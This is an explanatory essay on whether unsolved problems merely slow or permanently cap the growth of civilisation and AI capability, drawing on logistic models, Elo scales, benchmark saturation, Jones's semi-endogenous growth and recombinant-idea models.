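# Do unsolved problems cap the growth of intelligence and civilisation, or only slow it?

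## The difference between slowing growth and capping it

Civilisations grow partly by solving problems, so an unsolved problem can hold growth back. It can slow growth by making each further step take longer, or cap it at a level that growth will never pass. A cap differs in kind from even a very bad slowdown, because a civilisation that is only slowed eventually reaches any level if it lasts long enough.

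Distinguishing slower growth from a cap requires separating a quantity's level from its growth rate. The *level* is how much of it there is at a given moment, such as the number of people alive or the world's yearly economic output. The *growth rate* is the proportional increase per unit of time. An economy that goes from 100 to 102 in a year has grown by 2%, and so has one that goes from 1,000 to 1,020, although the second added ten times as much. Absolute growth (the amount added) and the growth rate can move in opposite directions, so it helps to check which one a writer means.

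When the growth rate stays constant, growth is exponential:

dA/dt = kA

Here A is the level, k is the growth rate and dA/dt is absolute growth, the amount A gains per unit of time. If the level starts at A₀, it reaches A₀e^(kt) after time t, where e is about 2.718. At 2% a year the level doubles roughly every 35 years, and nothing in the equation ever stops the growth.

A *ceiling*, or cap, is a finite level that a quantity never passes, however long growth is given. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published the standard equation for growth under a ceiling in 1838, as a model of population:

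dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling. Biologists call it the carrying capacity, which the textbook publisher OpenStax defines as the largest population that an environment can sustain indefinitely. While A is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. As A approaches K the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth dies away, a slowing that goes by the name of *saturation*. The solution is

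A(t) = K / (1 + ((K − A₀)/A₀) · e^(−kt))

and its graph is the *logistic curve*, or S-curve: nearly exponential at first, then bending, then flattening just under the ceiling. Absolute growth is fastest at the *inflection point*, which on this curve lies at exactly half the ceiling. A *plateau* is a looser notion, any stretch with little or no growth. The flat top of an S-curve is a plateau, and so is a pause that ends after ten years.

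*Population Growth and the Logistic Equation*, a textbook section from the American Institute of Mathematics, fits the equation to world population data from 1998 to 2010. As the population rose from 5.9 to 6.8 billion, its growth rate fell almost along the straight line 0.025 − 0.002P, where P is the population in billions. That line reaches zero at 12.5 billion, which is the model's ceiling. But the data stop at 6.8 billion, so the ceiling depends on the line staying straight far beyond the last observation, a persistent difficulty with fitting S-curves.

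### Three civilisations

Three hypothetical civilisations start at level 1, in arbitrary units, in year 0. The baseline civilisation grows at 2% a year without obstacles. In the slowed one, an unsolved problem reduces growth to 0.5% a year. The capped one follows the logistic equation, with the baseline's 2% as k and a ceiling of 10. With continuous compounding, they develop as follows.

| Year | Baseline | Slowed | Capped |
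|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 55 | 2.7 | 8.6 |
| 500 | 22,000 | 12.2 | just under 10 |
| 1,000 | 485 million | 148 | just under 10 |

An observer in year 100 would conclude from every measure available that the slowed civilisation had the worse problem. The capped civilisation can never grow past 10, but it is almost three times as large as the slowed one and is growing at 1.1% a year, more than double the slowed one's rate. Its absolute growth is also still increasing, because the inflection point is not until about year 110.

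Around year 165, the capped civilisation's growth rate drops below 0.5%, which is the first clear warning. Its level stays ahead of the slowed civilisation's for almost three more centuries. Around year 460, the slowed civilisation passes 10 and keeps rising. It reaches every level the baseline reaches, but takes four times as long. It gets to level 10 in year 460 instead of 115, and to level 1,000 in about year 1,380 instead of 345.

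A short record can therefore make the less serious obstacle look like the more serious one, and a higher cap makes this error more likely. With a cap of 1,000, the capped civilisation would have reached 7.3 in year 100, compared with 7.4 for the baseline. Few real measurements of progress are precise enough to detect a difference that small.

### Four outcomes

"Slowed" and "capped" are the simplest cases, but in practice an unsolved problem can leave growth in any of four conditions. A flattening curve alone often doesn't show which one.

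In the simplest case, the growth rate falls to a lower value and then holds steady, as in the slowed civilisation. Growth is still exponential, so it can still reach any level.

Growth can also keep slowing for ever without reaching a ceiling. This is easy to mistake for a cap because the relative growth rate falls towards zero in both cases. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper on AI systems that help to build their successors, tabulates how a quantity develops under different growth laws, including many that produce this kind of slowing. If absolute growth is the same at every level, the level rises linearly with time. If it is inversely proportional to the level, the level rises as the square root of time. If it shrinks exponentially as the level rises, the level grows only as the logarithm of time. In all three cases, the level eventually passes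 any finite value.

What separates them from the logistic curve is whether absolute growth falls to zero at some finite level. Under the logistic equation it does, at K. Under the laws just listed it either stays constant or keeps shrinking, but it is above zero at every level, so each further step takes a finite time and no step is the last. (This holds where growth depends on the level alone. If the effort behind growth also dries up over time, growth can fizzle out for that reason.)

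Slowed growth and capped growth are mathematically distinct, but the difference can matter little in practice. Suppose a civilisation starts at level 1 with 2% annual growth, and its absolute growth then shrinks exponentially as its level rises. It has no ceiling, but it needs about 405,000 years to reach level 10 and some 9 billion years to reach level 20, which is too slow for the lack of a ceiling to affect anyone's planning. A civilisation that adds a constant 0.02 a year also has no ceiling, and it reaches level 10 in year 450. Ruling out a ceiling therefore still leaves open how long the next tenfold gain would take.

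Growth may instead stop and later resume. The baseline civilisation might stall in year 100, stay at 7.4 for two centuries, then find the missing solution and return to growing 2% a year. It would pass 10 in about year 315 and 1,000 in about year 545, both well before the slowed civilisation does. The stall delays each milestone by exactly 200 years. Yet in year 250, people would look back on 150 years without growth, which resembles a cap much more than anything in the slowed civilisation's history does.

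The fourth condition is a permanent ceiling, which may come from the laws of nature or from a solvable problem that nobody ever solves. In the second case, the civilisation stops short of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls technological maturity, the state in which a civilisation has attained nearly all the important capabilities that are physically possible.

The world economy shows how hard it is to tell which condition applies. Magnus Vinding's essay *The future of growth* (2017) puts its growth at around 6% a year in 1965 and about 3% after it had doubled in size three times, a decline Vinding considers unprecedented in economic history. He argues on physical grounds that growth rates must fall close to zero fairly soon on a cosmic timescale, but he leaves open whether the present decline is the start of that or a dip before faster growth. That caution seems right, because we would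 expect to see a halved growth rate early on in any of the four conditions.

A quantity can also keep rising indefinitely when the speed of its growth is limited. Ord points out that if its gain per year is capped, its growth settles into a straight line, and if its growth rate is capped, it settles into an exponential. Ord thinks one such limit is particularly likely in AI research, a minimum *generation time*, which is the time that one round of an improvement loop takes. However capable AI systems become, designing and training the next one will probably take some minimum period. That would rule out the most explosive kinds of growth but would not cap the level that AI could eventually reach.

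### What a delay costs and what a ceiling costs

Slowing growth delays what a civilisation can achieve, while capping it rules out everything above the cap for as long as the civilisation lasts. For anyone concerned with the long-term future, the second loss is usually far greater. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) sets out the reasoning in a related case. Advanced technology could sustain a vast number of happy lives across the accessible universe, so every year of delay in developing it means that some of those lives are never lived. On some plausible assumptions, Bostrom finds this loss extremely large. He still concludes that standard utilitarians should care more about whether humanity ever spreads beyond Earth than about how soon it does. The same argument applies to caps on growth, because never spreading beyond Earth would keep humanity under a low cap.

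Even writers who build on Bostrom's paper confuse the two losses. According to the EA Forum's reference entry *astronomical waste*, writers typically use his phrase to mean the loss when expansion fails or goes wrong, but his title referred to the loss from delay. The entry mentions "astronomical stakes" as a possible name for the loss from failed or flawed expansion.

A cap does more harm than a slowdown if one gives the distant future real weight and expects civilisation to survive that long. If each civilisation's level, summed over the years, is a crude measure of the good it does, the slowed civilisation's total overtakes the capped one's only around year 670, two centuries after its level does. With the future discounted at 3% a year, the all-time totals are 100 for the baseline, about 65 for the capped civilisation and 40 for the slowed one, so the cap is the lesser harm. The cap is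 also the lesser harm for a civilisation that is unlikely to survive its first few centuries.

The question became pressing for intelligence when the statistician I. J. Good (1965) published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He argued that a machine far surpassing every human in all intellectual activities would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build machines better than itself. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

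Good's argument describes how growth might take off but leaves open where it would end. Growth can outpace any exponential for a while and still level off in an S-curve. Ord warns that an intelligence explosion could stop significantly below the limits of intelligence itself, though discussions sometimes assume that only those limits would stop it. He also shows that existing data alone cannot settle whether growth will run away, because the answer depends on the growth law at levels nobody has yet observed. For the same reason, the data cannot settle whether growth has a ceiling.

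### The order of questions

For that reason the measured curve should come late in any judgement about an unsolved problem. It is better to work through the questions in this order:

1. Which quantity is growing? A test score cannot pass 100%, while the ability behind it may have a long way to go.
2. What is its growth law? In particular, does absolute growth reach zero at some finite level, or only get smaller?
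3. Does the unsolved problem hold back everything else, or can other inputs make up for it?
4. Is there a hard limit that no amount of effort can pass, and how much *headroom* is left, meaning the factor by which the quantity can still grow before it gets there?
5. If the problem does have a solution, could a civilisation fail to find it for good?
6. What ceiling, if any, do the data support, and how much would that estimate move with a few more years of observations?
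7. Does the record of science, the economy, brains and AI systems fit the answers to the first six?

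## Choosing what to measure

A claim that growth has levelled off is incomplete without a quantity and a scale. In *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecasts that the world's use of primary energy (energy in fuels and other natural sources, before conversion) will peak at 717 exajoules in 2035, 8% above today's level, and fall to 672 by 2060. It expects electricity consumption to double over the same period, so whether energy growth ends in 2035 depends on which of the two is measured.

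Wood Mackenzie cites a UN projection of 8.2 billion people in 2025 and 10.0 billion in 2060. On those numbers, primary energy per person falls by about a sixth while electricity per person rises by more than 60%. The two probably diverge in part because primary energy includes the heat that coal and gas plants waste. Replacing a coal or gas plant with wind turbines can lower primary energy without anybody using less electricity, so a peak in primary energy is weak evidence about how much people can do with energy.

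### Six candidate quantities

Population is the easiest of the usual candidates to count, and forecasters expect it to peak. Rhein-Zeitung's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* gives the UN's projection of a peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of only 9 billion, as early as 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). Both peaks result from falling birth rates, which have dropped from an average of four children per woman in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 now. This mechanism differs from the crowding in Verhulst's equation, and such a peak is not yet a ceiling because population could grow again if birth rates recovered.

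Total output can keep growing after population stops growing. If population stayed at 9 billion while output per person grew by 2% a year, total output would also grow by 2% a year. Each of the six quantities that people most often have in mind can stop growing while something else of interest continues to grow.

| Quantity | Usual unit | What can still rise if it goes flat |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People | Output and knowledge per person |
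| Energy use | Exajoules a year | Useful work from each joule |
| Output per person | Inflation-adjusted income a year | Total output, if population grows |
| Stock of knowledge | None agreed; papers and patents stand in | The use that people make of what they know |
| Research capacity | Researchers, or computing power for AI | Results per researcher |
| Problem-solving ability | Test scores, win rates, task lengths | Ability beyond the hardest question in the test |

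Measuring knowledge takes particular care because knowledge is a stock, and most of the available numbers are flows. Suppose scientists start with 1,000 useful results and add 50 every year for ever. The yearly count stays flat, yet the stock grows without limit. The stock's growth rate falls from 5% in the first year to 2.5% once the total reaches 2,000. A report that "scientific output has stagnated" could refer to the yearly count, the stock or the growth rate, but only a flat stock would mean that knowledge had stopped growing.

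Research capacity is an input, so it is a poor substitute for results. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) put the growth of global research effort at under 5% a year and estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. If that continues, research capacity could grow very quickly even as population peaks. Their estimate rests largely on "effective compute", which multiplies growth in raw computing power by gains from better methods and does not measure how many problems have been solved. They combine a 4.5-fold yearly increase in training computation, a threefold gain from better training algorithms and an informally estimated threefold gain from improvements after the main training run, for a total of more than thirtyfold a year.

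### Chess progress on three scales

Problem-solving ability has no natural unit, so the choice of scale matters even more there. Chess is a good place to see this, because players have had a precise rating system for decades. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests, assigns each player a strength s. The odds that one player beats another are simply the ratio of their strengths. The Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, is the logarithm of that strength, stretched and shifted to match older chess ratings:

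R = 400 · log₁₀(s) + constant

A lead of 400 points therefore means ten times the strength, and odds of 10 to 1. The stronger player scores about 91% if a draw counts as half a win. Another 400 points multiplies the odds by ten again, to 100 to 1.

Suppose a program gains 50 Elo points every year and plays regular matches against an opponent of fixed strength that was its equal in year 0.

| Year | Elo lead | Strength relative to opponent | Expected score |
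|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The Elo lead rises in a straight line. Strength grows exponentially, at about 33% a year. The expected score equals s/(1 + s), where s is the relative strength, and it follows Verhulst's logistic curve exactly, with a ceiling of 100% and its inflection point in year 0. All three columns come from the same games. (Real ratings are rougher than this. They compare players only within one pool, and weak players beat strong ones more often than the formula predicts.)

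Ord criticises papers that contrast supposedly linear progress in chess with faster progress elsewhere. Chess progress is linear in Elo, but the same papers could equally have reported exponential gains in the odds of winning. He suspects there may be no fact of the matter about which scale is natural. If so, whether progress counts as exponential or linear depends on the scale as well as the system, and neither label alone can settle whether AI is slowing down.

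### What survives a change of scale

Whether growth has a ceiling depends less on the choice of measure than the shape of the growth curve does. Ord considers a measure A and its logarithm, B = log A. If A grows exponentially, B grows linearly, and if A grows as the tenth power of time, B grows only as ten times the logarithm of time. But A eventually passes every finite level if and only if B does, so taking the logarithm can change the curve's shape without adding or removing a ceiling.

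Ord calls two measures *similar* when unbounded growth in either implies unbounded growth in the other. Elo and strength are similar. Chess is a finite game, so perfect play exists, and even a perfect program has only a finite lead over an opponent that sometimes draws. Progress would stop there on both scales. A quantity and its logarithm would also reach infinity at the same moment, so the choice between them doesn't affect whether growth reaches infinity by a finite date, the most explosive kind in Ord's paper. But growth that is only faster than exponential can look modest on a logarithmic scale.

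Similar measures can still give very different estimates of the room for improvement. Suppose a program's strength is 1,000 and its ceiling is a million, so it can grow a thousandfold. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, its strength is 3 and its ceiling is 6, so it can only double. A statement such as "AI can improve by at most a factor of two" is therefore nearly meaningless unless the scale is specified.

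Other pairs of measures are not similar, and choosing between them can create or remove a ceiling. Ord's example is accuracy and mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but as it approaches 100%, the mean time between failures goes to infinity. An infinite value is possible because it only requires the system to be perfectly reliable at one kind of task.

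Ord borrows the term *coordinate singularity* from physics for an AI measure that goes to infinity because of how it is defined. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained a singularity at the event horizon (the boundary from which nothing escapes), and physicists took decades to establish that it came from his coordinates. Ord treats the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, as roughly the same kind of measure as mean time between failures.

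Language models offer a practical version of the same pair. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the length of task that a model can finish from its accuracy on a single step. If the model gets each step right with probability p, it completes t steps without error with probability pᵗ. The length H at which its success rate falls to s is then

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

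With s at 50%, the numbers develop as follows.

| Accuracy per step | Average steps up to the first failure | Task length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 100 | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 6,931 steps |

Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the achievable task ten times as long, even though it looks like a trivial gain on a short test. A chart of step accuracy would therefore level off over the same period in which a chart of task length showed exponential growth.

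The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. To see how far real models depart from this, Sinha and colleagues gave them a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but without room to reason before answering, even the best of those tested this way fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have lasted 69 turns. Accuracy fell partly because the models made more errors when their earlier errors were in the context. So the table overstates how long these models would have lasted at a given accuracy. The larger point holds, because models that tied on the first step differed widely in how long they could continue,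 and larger models lasted longer. Models that reason before answering did far better. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and the next best managed 432.

Measures of growth can also diverge because AI may improve in some fields but not others. Ord points out that even unlimited effective compute might leave an AI system poor at some intellectual tasks. Much recent progress relies on training with problems whose answers a program can check, and performance may plateau in fields without such checks. Research capacity, as MacAskill and Moorhouse measure it, could then grow very rapidly while problem-solving ability in those fields did not improve.

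### When the test is full

A thermometer that stops at 50 °C will read 50 in an oven. Tests of ability have the same defect, an *instrument ceiling*, which is the highest value a measure can register, however high the true value is. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) study this ceiling in benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare AI models. They call a benchmark saturated when its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. They call it stagnated when the leading models tie well below that level. A new kind of model may then spread the scores out again.

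Akhtar and colleagues' index rates 29 of 60 language benchmarks as having high or very high saturation. The index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the likely error in their scores, so the result depends on how that error is estimated. If those two models score 95% and 94% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions, the default setting gives a saturation of 0.91 out of 1. It treats the benchmark as if it had only 100 questions, to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the study. Using all 10,000 questions reduces the figure almost to zero. Akhtar and colleagues report that only 18% of their benchmarks stay in the same saturation band, out of five, after this switch, although the ranking barely changes. The index also takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which the top five models all score 40% would count as highly saturated. The 29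 is therefore a rough count of benchmarks that no longer separate the leading models, including some that no model has come close to solving.

Benchmark scores can also stop rising because models have mastered the task. A system that always adds two numbers correctly cannot become more accurate at addition, but it may still be improving at everything else.

Errors in a benchmark can also make scores level off. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that some tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems, rejected working solutions. A model that could solve every problem would still have scored below 100%.

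The best check is to make the task harder or longer and run the tied models again. If their scores now differ, the old test was too easy or too short to distinguish them. Sinha and colleagues did this by extending a one-step sum to many steps. If the models remain tied, the result is harder to interpret, because the new test may be too noisy or the models may share a weakness that a later model will overcome. Open-ended scales need the same check. The time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but METR, the research organisation that publishes it, cannot measure reliably beyond the longest tasks it has.

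### A checklist

1. Start from the decision at hand. A power company needs a forecast of electricity demand, and someone asking whether science can continue needs a measure of results.
2. State the unit, and whether the number is a stock or a flow, a total or an average per person.
3. Find out whether the scale has a top, and whether that top comes from the world or from the person who designed the scale.
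4. Redraw the curve with logarithms and drop any conclusion that changes.
5. Look for a second measure that is not similar to the first, and check whether it has flattened as well.
6. Compare the gaps between the leaders with the measurement error, then try a harder task.

Some signs suggest that the measure is the wrong one:

- The supposed ceiling is just the highest possible mark, such as 100%.
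- The measure could go to infinity without anything remarkable happening in the world.
- It counts money, people or computing power, while the claim is about what they achieve.
- It compares each system only with its rivals, so a whole field can improve while every rating stays the same.
- Its definition, or the set of tasks behind it, changed during the period in question.

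## When harder problems slow growth and when they stop it

Problems tend to get harder as a field matures because people solve the easy ones first. This leads to *diminishing returns*, where each further unit of effort adds less than the one before. Growth can keep slowing without having a ceiling, as the example of square-root growth showed. Whether there is a ceiling depends on the *growth law*, the equation that gives the speed of growth from the level already reached and the effort applied.

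### Speed that depends only on the level

In the simplest growth laws, speed depends on nothing except the level:

dA/dt = f(A)

A small gain dA at speed f(A) takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the length of the whole climb from a starting level A₀ to a higher level A₁:

t = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to A₁

Suppose the growth speed f changes smoothly with the level reached and stays above zero, however far it falls. Between any two finite levels, f then has a lowest value above zero, and the climb takes at most the distance between them divided by that value. Growth therefore reaches every finite level in a finite time. The *zero-speed test* for a ceiling is to check whether f falls to zero at some finite level, as it does under the logistic equation.

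Take a speed of 1/A, starting from A = 1. Doubling the level halves the speed. The integral gives t = (A² − 1)/2, so

A = √(1 + 2t)

The level reaches 10 at t = 49.5, 100 at about t = 5,000 and 1,000 at about t = 500,000. Each tenfold gain takes roughly a hundred times as long as the one before. There is still no ceiling, because the rate at which the level rises, 1/A, is above zero at every finite level.

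The same distinction holds when progress comes in separate steps. If the first step adds 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, the total has no limit, because the third and fourth steps together add more than 1/2, as do the next four, the next eight and so on. The total passes 10 after about 12,400 steps. With steps of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on (1/n² instead of 1/n), the total is 1.635 after 100 steps and never passes 1.645. The steps shrink towards zero in both series, so we can't tell from shrinking steps alone whether there is a ceiling.

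The zero-speed test gives the right answer for both series if we treat step size as a function of the level reached. If the nth step is 1/n², the distance left to the limit after n steps is about 1/n, so the next step is roughly the square of that distance and falls to zero at the limit. If the nth step is 1/n, step size shrinks exponentially as the level rises but stays above zero at every level.

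### Adding up the effort

Research also depends on how many people do it. In many early models of growth through research, the growth rate of knowledge was proportional to the number of researchers, so a larger research force meant permanently faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this prediction. His alternative is the standard model of *semi-endogenous growth*, in which ideas get harder to find and steady growth needs growing research effort:

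dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the stock of knowledge, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is above zero and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of knowledge is δL^λ/A^β. Each time knowledge doubles, keeping that rate steady takes twice the effective research effort, L^λ, if β is 1, and eight times as much if β is 3.

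To find out whether this growth has a ceiling, multiply both sides by A^(β−1). The left-hand side becomes A^(β−1) · dA/dt, which is the rate of change of A^β/β. Adding up both sides over time then gives

A(t)^β = A₀^β + βδ · E(t)

where E(t) is the accumulated effective effort, the sum of L^λ over all the years up to t. Nothing else on the right-hand side changes. Knowledge is therefore capped exactly when total effective effort over all time is finite, which makes a second test, the *finite-effort test*. The exponent β has a large influence on how high a given amount of effort will take us, but none on whether there is a ceiling.

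| Number of researchers | Accumulated effort | Knowledge in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Grows at a constant rate n | Grows exponentially | Grows exponentially, at a rate of λn/β |
| Stays constant | Grows in a straight line | Rises for ever, as t^(1/β) |
| Falls as 1/t (with λ = 1) | Grows as the logarithm of t | Rises for ever, extremely slowly |
| Falls at a constant rate | Approaches a finite total | Approaches a ceiling |

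We need the second test because the zero-speed test works only when speed depends on the level alone. In the last case, speed is above zero at every level and every moment, yet growth never gets past a certain point.

The first row contains Jones's best-known conclusion, that the long-run growth rate depends on population growth. Growth can run faster for a while if a society puts a rising share of its people into research. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), Jones concludes that the United States has grown faster than its long-run rate for more than 50 years because of rising education, more research and a better allocation of resources. He infers that growth at the frontier could slow markedly. Under this law, growth would then continue exponentially at a lower rate, with no ceiling as long as the number of researchers keeps growing.

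### A shrinking population

That number may not keep growing. In high-income countries, women already have fewer than two children on average. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out what happens to the standard growth models if world population shrinks at a constant rate η instead of levelling off. Knowledge then approaches

A* = A₀ · (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

where g is the initial growth rate of knowledge. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result, because living standards stagnate while the population dwindles towards nothing. His version has no separate class of researchers. Everyone produces goods and occasionally ideas at the same time, so L is the whole population.

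Suppose knowledge initially grows by 2% a year, the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, and λ is 1. Knowledge then levels off at 3 times its starting level if β = 1, and at about 1.9 times (the cube root of 7) if β = 3.

| Year | Constant, β = 1 | Shrinking, β = 1 | Constant, β = 3 | Shrinking, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
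| 200 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 500 | 11 | just under 3 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Limit | none | 3 | none | 1.9 |

A workforce that shrinks by 1% a year forever does exactly as much work in total as the original workforce would do in 100 years. The ceiling on knowledge in the shrinking case is therefore the level that a constant workforce would reach in year 100, for either value of β.

The table also shows that the two cases are hard to tell apart early on. After 50 years with β = 3, knowledge has risen by 60% with a constant number of researchers and by 50% with a shrinking number. Counting researchers would distinguish the two cases much sooner than measuring knowledge would.

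Jones's own illustration assumes slower growth, starting at 1% a year, and a population that shrinks by 1% a year. With values of β that fit case studies of research, he finds that income per person would level off at 1.6–1.9 times today's level. In the older models, where ideas don't get harder to find, it would still stagnate, but at 2.7 times today's level. The ceiling in these models therefore comes from the loss of people, and harder ideas lower it. The population decline couldn't go on forever anyway, since a population of 8 billion shrinking by 1% a year would fall to one person after about 2,300 years.

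Jones points out that a constant population of any size always produces some new ideas, so living standards rise without bound, though ever more slowly. If the shrinking civilisation with β = 1 stabilises after 200 years, with 13.5% of its original researchers, it no longer has a ceiling. But it reaches level 10 only in about year 2,890, compared with year 450 for a civilisation whose research force never shrank.

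In an essay for the Niskanen Center, the think-tank writer Lindsey treats these two situations as one. He asks whether progress is merely wading through "molasses" or heading for a "brick wall", and he thinks the most plausible wall is diminishing returns combined with a research workforce that is "flat or declining". Under Jones's law, a flat workforce would only slow progress, while a declining one would stop it. Lindsey is right that the share of people in research cannot rise for ever, but reaching that limit would not cap knowledge if the population were stable or growing.

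The finite-effort test also separates remedies that raise the ceiling from those that could remove it. Lindsey suggests immigration to the most innovative countries, more research in poorer ones and a worldwide search for missed talent, but calls all of these stopgaps. He is right if the population keeps shrinking, because they multiply a finite total of research effort by a limited factor, and the result is still finite. In the example above, doubling research effort raises the ceiling from 3 to 5 if β is 1, and from 1.9 to 2.4 if β is 3. Even if 1% of people did research at first and everybody else joined them overnight, the ceilings would be 201 and 8.4. The ceiling disappears only if research effort stops dying away. Lindsey's more speculative proposals could achieve that, including therapies that greatly extend life, artificial wombs and AI researchers.

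The timing of policy may also matter. Jones extends his model to let parents choose how many children to have, and in his main case they choose too few to replace themselves. Parents ignore the benefit that other people would get from their children's ideas, so a fertility subsidy could improve on their choices. If the subsidy comes early enough, population and income both grow exponentially for ever. In Jones's calibration, which starts with productivity growing at 2% a year, the subsidy still works when growth has slowed to 1% or even 0.25%. At about 0.1% it comes too late, because there is already so much knowledge per person that another person's ideas hardly add to it. Even the best policy then leaves the population shrinking towards zero. The threshold depends on Jones's assumptions about preferences and the importance of ideas, and he stresses that none of this is a forecast. AI, an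 end to death or natural selection for wanting large families could each keep research effort from shrinking.

Jones also leaves out the loss of knowledge. He cites the economist Michael Kremer, who noted that technology on Tasmania declined over thousands of years but thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole. Even a small loss could matter in the long run. Suppose researchers' discoveries initially add 2% a year, while 0.1% of all knowledge disappears each year. With a constant number of researchers, the growth rate is 0.02/A^β − 0.001, where A is the level of knowledge and starts at 1. Growth falls to zero when A^β reaches 20, so knowledge stops growing at 20 times its starting level if β is 1 and at 2.7 times if β is 3. Without this loss, the same number of researchers could keep increasing knowledge without limit.

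### Do ideas run out?

The exponent β describes how quickly research gets harder, but not why. One possible reason is that the supply of ideas is limited. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) gave a reason to doubt this by treating new ideas as combinations of old ones. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) repeats Weitzman's example of Thomas Edison, who came up with the domestic electric lighting network by combining his light bulb with the existing gas distribution system.

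If each of N ingredients can be either in or out of a recipe, there are 2^N possible recipes. Ten ingredients allow 1,024, and a hundred allow more than 10^30. Good recipes can also become ingredients, and there are soon more candidates than people could examine. Effort is then the scarce input again, and *Recombinant Growth* places the ultimate limit to growth in our ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones.

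A huge supply of combinations is little use if nearly all of them are bad. When the economist Paul Romer presented such calculations at a seminar, George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of the combinations were like "chicken ice cream". The story comes from *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022), which models how much the best idea, or "recipe", improves as people try more of them. In the model, each recipe's quality is a random draw from a fixed probability distribution, and people use only the best recipe found so far.

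After K recipes, the chance that the next one sets a new record is about 1/K, whatever the distribution of quality, because each recipe is equally likely to be the best. The sum of 1/K over all K is infinite, so new records never stop coming. How much they add depends on the distribution's upper tail, which describes how rare exceptionally good recipes are. The following table gives the quality that one recipe in K exceeds, which is roughly the quality of the best of K recipes. The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons along a row are meaningful.

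| Distribution of quality | Best of a thousand | Best of a million | Best of a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 10 | 9.99 | just under 10 | just under 10 |
| Gompertz (very thin tail) | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Normal (bell curve) | 3.1 | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 13.8 | 27.6 |
| Pareto, with exponent 2 (thick tail) | 32 | 1,000 | 1 million |

Only the first row has a ceiling, because it is the only one with a best possible recipe. But under the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model lifespans, reaching a quality of 10 would require trying so many recipes that the number has more than 9,500 digits. In theory progress only slows, but no civilisation that could exist could try that many recipes, so in practice progress is capped.

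Economists had thought that steady exponential growth needed a thick tail. Samuel Kortum showed in 1997 that an exponentially growing number of draws from a Pareto distribution produces such growth, while the same number of draws from an exponential distribution improves the best idea only linearly. Jones shows that thin tails can be enough if the number of recipes tried grows combinatorially. If researchers try all 2^N recipes from N ingredients, and N grows exponentially, the best draw from a normal or exponential distribution also grows exponentially. Under the Gompertz distribution, it still grows only linearly.

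Much depends on how many recipes researchers can evaluate. Going from 30 ingredients to 31 adds more than a billion recipes, and Jones's model assumes that people learn the quality of them all. If each researcher could try only a fixed number, as Weitzman's processing limit suggests, the number of recipes tried would grow no faster than research effort, and growth from thin tails would be much slower. Some evidence supports Jones. Combinatorial growth implies that the number of record-breaking ideas per year rises, whereas Pareto draws imply that it stays constant. Counts of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have risen substantially, but they also reflect patent law and pressure to publish, so I would treat them as only modest support.

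AI could ease the processing limit by helping people find promising combinations, but it may not speed up growth as much as that suggests. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, firms choose how distant the ideas they combine are. Distant combinations fail more often but achieve more when they work. Automation makes research tasks easier, but it also helps competitors, so a successful firm keeps its monopoly for less time. Past a certain degree of automation, firms may shift to safer, more incremental research. The growth rate of knowledge can then keep rising, because innovations arrive more often, or it can fall. The model has not been fitted to data, and it concerns the speed of growth more than its limits.

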